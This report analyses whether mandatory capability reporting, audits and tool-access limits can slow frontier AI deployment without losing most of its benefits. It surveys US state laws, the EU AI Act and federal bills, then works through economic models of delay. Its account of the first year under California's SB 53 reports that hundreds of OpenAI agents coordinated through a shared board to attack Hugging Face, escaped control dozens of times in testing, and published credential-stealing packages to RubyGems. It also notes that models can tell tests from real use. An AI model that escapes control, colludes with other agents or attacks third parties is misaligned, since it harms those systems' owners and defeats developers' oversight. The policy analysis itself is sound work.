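# Mandatory capability reporting and restricted tool access for general-purpose AI: whether they can slow deployment without losing most of the benefits

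## What the proposed regime consists of and how to judge it

Lawmakers, researchers and some AI companies have proposed rules for developers of the most capable AI models. Developers would have to report what their models can do, admit independent auditors, and limit which tools the models can use and who can use the models. Supporters want the added time and outside scrutiny, while critics fear that useful technology would arrive late or not at all. In the United States, several states have passed laws on disclosure or audits, but the more forceful federal bills have yet to become law, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States* (2026). Whether such rules could slow deployment enough to reduce risk and still keep most of the economic and scientific benefit depends a good deal on the version considered.

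### Models that answer and models that act

General-purpose AI means a model that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other applications. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models. Statutes usually identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

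Suppose a café owner wants to change her milk supplier. She asks a model that can only reply with text, and it compares two price lists and drafts an order, but it mistakes a price per crate for a price per litre. She may not notice the mistake, but nothing is ordered until she sends the draft. Suppose the same model also has a browser and a code runner, which is a program that executes the code a model writes. The model opens both suppliers' websites, runs a script to total a year's orders, logs in to her account and submits the order itself, so the same mistake leads to a delivery of forty crates of milk.

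Tool access is a model's ability to act through other software, such as a browser, a code runner, email or a payment system. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controls for systems with such access, defines tools as functions that gather information or cause side effects. It describes a loop in which a control program gives the model the task and a record of what it has done so far, and the model either names the next tool to use or declares the task complete. If the model names a tool, the control program runs it and repeats the loop. A system that works this way is an AI agent. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, agents carry more risk than chat systems because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the software around a model and the computing power used to run it contribute to both its abilities and its risks. A test of the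 model alone can therefore miss what it can do with tools.

### The three parts and the delay each one brings

A capability report is a document, required by law, in which a developer states what a model can do in dangerous domains and how the developer tested this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the underlying tests look for abilities that the developer has named in advance, and the results feed into later decisions about the model. The rule delays release only if it requires extra testing, and the blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the large developers already test before release. If the report consists of work a company would have done anyway, it may add a few days of writing.

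An independent audit is a check of a developer's claims and practices by a party the developer does not control. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors need deep access to non-public information and should examine the whole company, including its security and internal decisions, instead of one product at a time. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. They also warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Requiring an audit before every release (and perhaps every large update) will delay every release, whereas an annual audit of the company need not delay any particular one.

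The third part, limits on tools, differs from the others because it can withhold some of a model's uses without delaying its release. A permission tier is a level of tool access granted for a given model, user or task. In the café, the lowest tier might let the model read websites, a middle tier might let it fill a basket for the owner to order, and a high tier might let it pay up to some limit. Narrow versions are already common. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline's customer agent that can look up tickets and issue refunds but has no internet access and cannot run arbitrary code. Vetted access means releasing a model or function only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Staged release means giving the model to successively larger groups, with a check between stages.

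A rule can require time for testing, add time spent waiting for a decision, or block some uses. A capability report mostly requires testing time, while a permission tier mostly blocks uses. Waiting occurs only when someone outside the company has to decide, and its length depends on how quickly that person works. Some economists see the delay as the purpose of such rules. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, a stress test of rapid AI adoption (2026), treats mandatory evaluation and staged deployment as ways to hold adoption below the speed at which the economy becomes unstable.

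### From disclosure to prior approval

The weakest regime requires only disclosure. The developer publishes its reports and releases the model when it likes, and any pressure on it comes from customers, journalists, investors or later lawsuits. California's law of this type took effect in January 2026.

The next form of oversight is audit without veto, in which an outside party checks the developer's claims. An adverse finding may embarrass the developer, alarm its insurers or give a regulator grounds for an inquiry, but it does not stop the release. Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028.

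A stronger regime lets the government block a model's release in defined cases. Release remains the default, and the government must justify stopping it. The strength of this power depends on how those cases are defined. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the government could halt a model only if it persuaded a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

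The strictest option is an approval rule, or licensing, under which a company may not release a product until an authority permits it. The idea predates the present bills. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND both told the US Senate that they favoured licensing. In December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a model bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, that would require independent safety testing before use or deployment and ban the most dangerous systems.

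If the agency is slow or understaffed, a model ships by default when the agency only has the power to block it, but waits, perhaps for a long time, when the agency must approve it first. Some proposals fall between the two, such as a House bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would set a 30-day government review, with a possible 30-day extension, and let the developer deploy if the government missed its deadline. A stalled agency could therefore delay deployment by at most about two months, though a developer that had received recommendations would generally have to carry them out first.

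### Slower deployment is not slower development

Deployment means making a system available for use, and development means training more capable models. Most of the regime described so far applies to deployment, so a company that must hold a finished model for sixty days can spend that time training the next one. It can also deploy the held model internally, which means using it inside the company before or without public release. A release rule may slow development indirectly by delaying revenue, but it may also give the developer two months of private use of a model that nobody outside can examine.

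In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents inside structured tests, whereas the breach began inside such a test with an unreleased model.

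*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one, and argued that a deployment licence alone might not be enough, partly because thieves can steal a model before its release. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, distinguished three licences, for the data centre, for training and for deployment.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for both kinds of slowing. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied Anthropic's legislative proposals of June 2026, called for mandatory testing and a power to block releases. In September 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for model capabilities to improve more slowly. Evidence about the first proposal is not enough to judge the second.

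### The case for and the case against

AI abilities change faster than anyone can gather evidence about their effects. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may be useless or harmful, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed. A delay before wide release eases the dilemma if someone uses it to look for faults while few people depend on the model. Amodei argues that extra time would have been worth little in 2023, because models then were too weak to display the faults that matter. Current models do display them, and he believes that another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He was writing about slower development, but the same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to delaying a release.

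Outsiders also need some way to check what developers claim. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would also help adoption, because hospitals, banks and insurers could deploy AI with more confidence. If they are right, part of the regime would speed up deployment.

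Perhaps the greatest advantage of tool limits is that they depend less on good tests than the other parts of the regime do. A model without access to a payment system cannot make a wrong payment, even if testers missed a flaw. This matters because test results before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

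The first objection to these measures is the loss of benefits. A laboratory that has to wait for a better model certainly loses something, while the chance that the wait prevented an accident can only be estimated. Amodei himself grants that regulation can reduce a technology's benefits and that regulators often lack the information to weigh them. Restrictions can even make people less safe. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* notes that it is difficult to restrict harmful cyber uses without slowing the people who build defences.

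Incumbents may turn the rules to their advantage. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, testers and auditors over billions in revenue, but a newcomer cannot. Excessive requirements could therefore lock in a handful of powerful firms, as Smith warns. Exempting smaller companies would reduce this risk. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would cover a developer of very large models only once its annual AI revenue passed $500 million or its annual research spending on AI passed $1 billion.

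Another objection is that rivals may not wait. Donald Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which falls well short of a shared limit on the pace of development. Amodei proposes to hold China back by other means, such as restrictions on advanced chips and protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This objection seems much weaker against a sixty-day review than against a year's pause in training, because a rival who is more than two months behind cannot overtake in two months. It is stronger where users can switch to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter,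 and which its developer cannot recall.

Some critics worry instead that the regime would be too weak. Thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling company would find hard to game. If no one can, the regime would have its drawbacks but add very little safety.

Much of the dispute is about what people learn during the delay. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, where wider use reveals a technology's effects, from learning by waiting, where time alone helps. Wider use risks irreversible harm, while waiting postpones the benefits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) argues that the delay needed to keep danger within a given limit depends on safety research. A short delay improves safety a lot if the research is productive, but meeting the same limit can take years if it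 is weak.

### Four quantities, and the next-best model

To judge any version of the regime one needs estimates of four things.

*Length of delay* is how much later a given user gets a model or function under the rule than they would have without it. It can differ between users. Under staged release, for example, a vetted hospital may wait a week and the public three months.

*Share of uses restricted* is the fraction of uses that the rule forbids or moves to a lower tier, out of all the uses people would have made of the model without the rule. Counting requests may be misleading, because two per cent of them could account for most of the danger, a large part of the scientific value, or, especially in cybersecurity, both.

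*Benefit lost* is the value that users and society forgo because of the delay and the restrictions together.

*Harm averted* is the expected harm that the rule prevents, minus any harm it causes, for example by slowing defenders. It is the hardest of the four to observe. According to Baker Botts, the incidents that leading developers have disclosed include no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths, so the record of past accidents provides little evidence about the rare disasters that the strongest proposals aim to prevent.

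The benefit lost should be measured against the next-best model, meaning the strongest one still available to a user when a stronger one is withheld. Suppose a bookkeeping job takes ten hours by hand, six hours with the best model on sale, and five and a half with a new model under review. Users then lose half an hour per job for as long as the review lasts. Comparing the new model with no AI would put the loss at four and a half hours, nine times the true figure. This error is easy to make because many published results use that comparison. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, cites studies in which programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster than programmers without them. Programmers would keep that gain if a new assistant were delayed by a month, because they could still use the old one.

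Users can still lose a lot compared with using the best available alternative. If the new model can do something no available model can, such as a step in drug discovery, the user loses the whole value of that step for the length of the delay. If a rule holds every new model for two months, users stay two months behind the frontier for as long as the rule lasts. For a tool limit, the alternative is usually to use the same model and have a person carry out the last steps by hand, which might be a trivial nuisance for a café but ruinous for a job that needs ten thousand steps.

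The harm a restriction prevents also depends on the next-best model. An attacker who cannot get the new model will use that one instead, so withholding the new model prevents only the damage that the weaker model could not have done. A strong, freely available alternative therefore reduces both the benefits lost to a restriction and the harm it prevents.

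## What current laws and bills require, and which of them can delay a release

The length of delay is the easiest of the four quantities to study in legal texts, because a reader can check whether a release has to wait for anything. In the United States, a release has to wait for very little. As of December 2026, no American AI statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Existing state laws require published documents, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. The European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a model, but it does not approve models before release. Stronger powers appear only in bills, drafts and recommendations.

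| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Covers | Reports and deadlines | Outside check | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report before deployment; incidents within 15 days | None required | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developers above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, model reports; incidents within 72 hours | State office and university centre | None |
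| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Similar to California | Annual audit from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | General-purpose models "with systemic risk" | Serious incidents "without undue delay" | EU AI Office | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| US executive order (June 2026) and White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies that agree | No legal duty | Government evaluators, outside auditors | None |
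| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committees, under revision | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Published framework, incident reports | Licensed verifiers for the largest | Verifiers need a licence, models do not |
| Senate draft | In negotiation, no text by mid-September | The most advanced models | Unsettled | In dispute | Government could block a release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Early private draft | The largest developers | Safety plans, model reports, incident reports | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge could halt a model |
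| California recommendations | Not binding | All developers for baseline standards, large ones for most duties | Critical incidents within 48 hours | Licensed auditors | Emergency shutdown order |

### Three state laws built on disclosure

The main duty in SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is for large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company will test its models for catastrophic harm, guard against that harm, respond to incidents and secure its systems. The law lets each company choose its own standards and methods but requires it to follow what it publishes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

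SB 53 ties only one duty to a model's release. Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish a transparency report on the model's capabilities, its limitations and the results of safety assessments, according to the National Law Review. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the report must also describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require their participation. A developer that already discloses this material in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, does not have to write anything new to comply, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Since the leading companies were publishing system cards before the law existed, SB 53 has probably barely delayed their releases.

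The other reports go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A large developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline shortens to 24 hours and the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police (statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack).

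How much these deadlines matter depends on what counts as an incident. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, from the legal research institute LawAI, goes through the four categories. Theft of a model's weights (its parameters) and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. A foreign state could therefore steal a model's weights without anyone having to report it to California. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks a developer cannot judge with confidence.

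The bill was stricter before amendments narrowed some of the incident categories to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The penalty would hardly matter to OpenAI or Google, so any force the law has must come mostly from publicity.

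New York's RAISE Act follows the same design with tighter deadlines and somewhat higher fines. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers, a news site for the payments industry. Developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027. A new office, DIGIT, will oversee them, and a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems and help review the safety frameworks. New York will therefore have public staff who can test companies' claims, which SB 53 does not provide for. However, a developer can release a model without waiting for their review.

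Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. Tam notes that Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

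### SB 53's first year

Outsiders cannot track how many incident reports developers have filed under SB 53, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests and the public receives only an annual, anonymised aggregate. Most of what is known about the law's first year therefore comes from incidents that companies disclosed for other reasons.

The largest of these was the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents found a shared message board during a security test, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB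 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener now calls the choice of the narrower law a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Other lawyers are less certain than Snow. In a separate commentary, LawAI writes that whether the breach triggered mandatory disclosure in California, New York or Illinois "seems far from clear". This uncertainty weakens a reporting rule almost as much as a clear exemption would, because a company that would rather stay silent can choose the reading that lets it.

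In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's own framework calls for special safeguards against deception and sabotage when a model reaches its "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The group said the model had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before deployment (Fortune (2026)). No authority has publicly confirmed the claim, but it illustrates how SB 53 could delay a release. If a framework promises a safeguard before deployment and the safeguard is not ready, the company must wait, publicly rewrite the framework or break the law. The weakness is that this applies only when a company has promised something definite.

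California's most forceful action so far relies on older law. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped control more than 80 times during testing, but made only 27 of those incidents public (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to its published technical reports. If an intrusion by 700 agents fell below SB 53's threshold, most of the other incidents probably did too.

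Bonta is seeking small penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones. Such an order could slow OpenAI's testing, and perhaps its releases, more than anything in SB 53, but it would take a long time to obtain and would bind only one company.

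*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November 2026, assesses how to put SB 53 into practice and defends the law's basic approach. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain ways to verify their claims. The report identifies three areas where California needs to do more. The state lacks enough people and organisations able to evaluate models, the government may not receive enough information about serious incidents, and the law was not designed for AI systems that fully automate the research used to build their successors. The shortage of evaluators limits what progress in the other two areas can achieve, because an agency can make little use of fuller incident reports if it has nobody to interpret them.

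According to LawAI, a developer reporting an incident under SB 53 has to give only the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. Nothing in the law lets Cal OES demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Cal OES also may not share a report with other developers whose systems have the same flaw, although they might be best placed to use it.

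In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety laws by requiring monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI may be more willing to support this requirement because its rivals would have the same duty.

### The European Union

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the Act covers smaller models.

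In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, LawAI doubts that the breach proves the European rule is better. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could cover the breach, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines therefore add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act, does the same. OpenAI has signed the Code, but neither the Code nor the guidelines are binding on courts.

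It is also unclear whether the Act applies to models that are not on the European market, and the breach mainly involved an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident under the Act. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

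The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. Article 93 of the Act lets it ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, two hundred times New York's highest penalty. The Commission has said it will focus on monitoring how well signatories follow the Code, and that signatories can expect "increased trust". This suggests that it will correspond with providers at length before it asks for a recall. A provider can launch a model in Europe without waiting for the Commission to respond, though the possibility of a recall might persuade a cautious provider to launch there later.

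### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The federal measures already in place can delay a release only if the company agrees. An executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to models before release, and Tam describes the administration's approach as including a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, considers the turn towards testing before release a reversal of the administration's earlier course. A company that gives the government access to a model may wait for the evaluators' findings or release the model before they finish.

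Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is legally unenforceable, although Donald Trump called it "morally binding". The accord could still matter if customers or insurers begin to expect the audits.

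General laws give the federal government more leverage than these arrangements do, and its most prominent use of those laws was unrelated to safety testing. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk under a 2018 procurement law, ordered its products removed from departmental systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Claude in work for the department. According to LawAI, a federal appeals court upheld the decision with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. A developer can therefore lose a large customer by limiting how its model is used. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 also happened without any American statute on model releases.

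### What the bills would add

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to Restrepo, an under secretary of commerce would write rules for safety frameworks and could adjust the computing threshold as technology changes. Large developers would publish frameworks and report incidents, and the very largest would have to hire licensed verification organisations to continually assess their governance, monitoring and precautions. These requirements are close to what California and Illinois already require, but they would apply nationally, and a federal official would decide who qualifies as an auditor.

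The bill's future is uncertain. Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only weaker state laws, widen incident reporting, and add audits and disclosure for AI that helps build new AI. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers, though in a friendlier House. A new bipartisan caucus of more than two dozen members also plans to write AI safety bills.

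The Senate draft goes further. It would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judges unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Stan, citing a September Reuters report, adds that negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. The senators leading the talks were Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The election has since shifted the balance between their parties.

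Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The danger would have to meet the bill's thresholds for damage and casualties, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered evaluators who found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours to tell the department, Baker Botts reports.

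The delay depends heavily on whether a model is blocked before or after a court hears the case. Under the Senate draft, a blocked model would presumably stay off the market while its developer sued, so a mistaken decision could deprive users of it for months. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available while the government gathered its case, so a slow court would prolong the risk to anyone the model endangered. With thresholds as high as Anthropic's, very few releases would come before a judge, and the power to block releases would add close to zero delay on average. It would protect against a rare disaster, but should not count as a way of slowing deployment in general.

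California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 combine an emergency power with heavier routine oversight. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Officials could also cap the use of AI to design its successors, which would slow development, unlike almost everything else in the table.

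California has already begun to regulate AI auditors, though it does not yet require frontier developers to hire them. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The recommendations would let the state license the verification organisations, revoke those licences, and perhaps assign auditors to companies. At a state hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, explained the reason for assigning auditors. He said they are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

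To use the shutdown power, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. Their order would take effect at once, with judicial review afterwards, and a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Such a power can interrupt a model already in use, but it does not delay every new release. If the required testing has to finish before release, it would probably cause more delay than the shutdown power.

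None of this is binding yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. A proposed ballot initiative came closer to requiring prior approval. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, it would have a commission certify large AI companies every year, review their notices of planned increases in AI capability, and in limited circumstances delay those increases. Among the federal proposals, the House bill most clearly tries to build a fixed wait into every covered release, with a 30-day government review that can be extended once.

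### Limits on tools, and how much of the regime is law

None of these enacted rules for frontier models sets permission tiers or lists the tools a model may use. Tam's survey includes restrictions on permissions only as advice, which no frontier AI law requires companies to follow. He suggests that businesses using AI consider restricting what their systems may do, and set up ways to switch off autonomous functions when necessary.

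Tool limits can still become binding indirectly. If a developer's published framework promises that only vetted users will get a model's full hacking abilities, SB 53 requires the developer to keep that promise as long as it remains in the framework. In the European Union, the Commission's power to restrict a model's availability might allow it to demand the removal of one function instead of a recall. California's proposed rule on the least restrictive measure could have a similar effect, since cutting a model's internet access may be enough to end an emergency. No court has yet tested these readings. Under each of them, a tool limit would follow from a company's promise or a regulator's intervention and would not apply to every covered model from the start.

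Of the three parts of the regime, capability reporting is largely in place. It is in force in California and the European Union and weeks away in New York and Illinois, but companies choose most of what goes into the reports. One state requires independent audits, with the first due in 2028. None of these laws requires tool limits. A developer that has published its framework and transparency report can give a new model a browser, a code runner and a payment account on the day of release, and offer it to every customer at once.

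## Economic models of slower adoption

Economists have built several models that compare the benefits lost to a delay with the harm it prevents. These models are easier to follow after some arithmetic on the lost benefits.

### What a delay costs

The inputs in this example are inventions. Suppose the benefit that people get from AI doubles every year, as models improve and more people use them, and a rule makes every release arrive *d* years late. On any given day users then have the benefit they would otherwise have had *d* years before. That earlier benefit was smaller by a factor of 2^d, so the share they lose is

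1 − 2^(−d).

Users lose 5.6% of the benefit with a delay of one month, 15.9% with three months and 50% with twelve months. The formula already compares each new model with the next-best one, because users keep all earlier models.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If the benefit grows by 20% a year instead of 100%, the same three delays reduce it by 1.5%, 4.5% and 16.7%. The formula probably overstates the loss, since it assumes that late releases hold back all growth. Some growth comes from people finding new uses for models already on sale, which a release rule does not slow. The formula also assumes that the rule keeps users behind permanently, whereas a single late release reduces their benefit only until it arrives.

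If 40% of the benefit comes from uses that need tools, and a limit on tool access denies 10% of those uses, users lose 40% × 10% = 4% of the benefit, provided the denied uses have average value. If the denied uses are worth three times the average, the loss is 12%. If they have average value but a person can finish each job by hand and keep half its value, the loss is 2%. A one-month delay, which leaves 94.4% of the benefit, combined with a 4% tool loss leaves users with 94.4% × 96% = 90.6%, a loss of 9.4%.

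To find the break-even point, let *p* be the yearly probability of a disaster without the rule, *q* the probability with it, *C* the cost of the disaster and *L* the benefit lost in a year. The expected cost is *pC* without the rule and *qC + L* with it. The rule is worth having if

(p − q) × C > L,

which means that the fall in the probability of disaster, times its cost, must exceed the benefit lost. Suppose AI is worth $500 billion a year and the disaster would cost $10 trillion. A loss of 9.4% comes to $47 billion, so the rule has to lower the yearly probability by 0.47 percentage points. If the yearly risk is 5%, the rule must remove about a tenth of it. If the risk is 1%, the rule must remove almost half.

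Anthropic's draft bill sets its damage threshold at $1 billion. By the same calculation, preventing a disaster of that size that was otherwise certain to happen this year would recover about a fiftieth of the rule's cost. A regime this expensive makes sense only if it prevents much larger disasters or a great many smaller ones.

The inequality takes the fall in probability as given. In practice, something that happens during the delay has to cause that fall, and the economic models differ on what that is.

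### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to be seriously harmful. If it does, the harm appears at a random moment in every sector that has switched, and some of these sectors cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after finding that they harm learning. The damage grows with the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when someone misuses it.

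Society learns about the risk of disaster as time passes. Each month without a disaster makes it slightly less likely that one is coming. The pace of this learning does not depend on how many sectors have switched.

A sector should switch when

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

The loss from being stuck with the new technology is the output the old technology would have produced, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Both are summed over the future and discounted.

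Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shop and a power company each produce 100 a year with the old technology and 110 with the new one. Output grows by 1% a year with the old technology and 3% with the new one, and society discounts the future at 5%. The new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and a firm that has switched has a 50% chance of being stuck with it. The damage would be 1.1 times the new output at the shop and 1.5 times at the power company. Both firms gain 10 a year by switching. The expected loss is 6.1 a year at the shop and 10.5 at the power company, so the shop should switch now and the power company should wait.

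As years pass without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. More sectors then pass the test for adoption, starting with those where the technology could do the least damage. The best adoption path in the model is therefore gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

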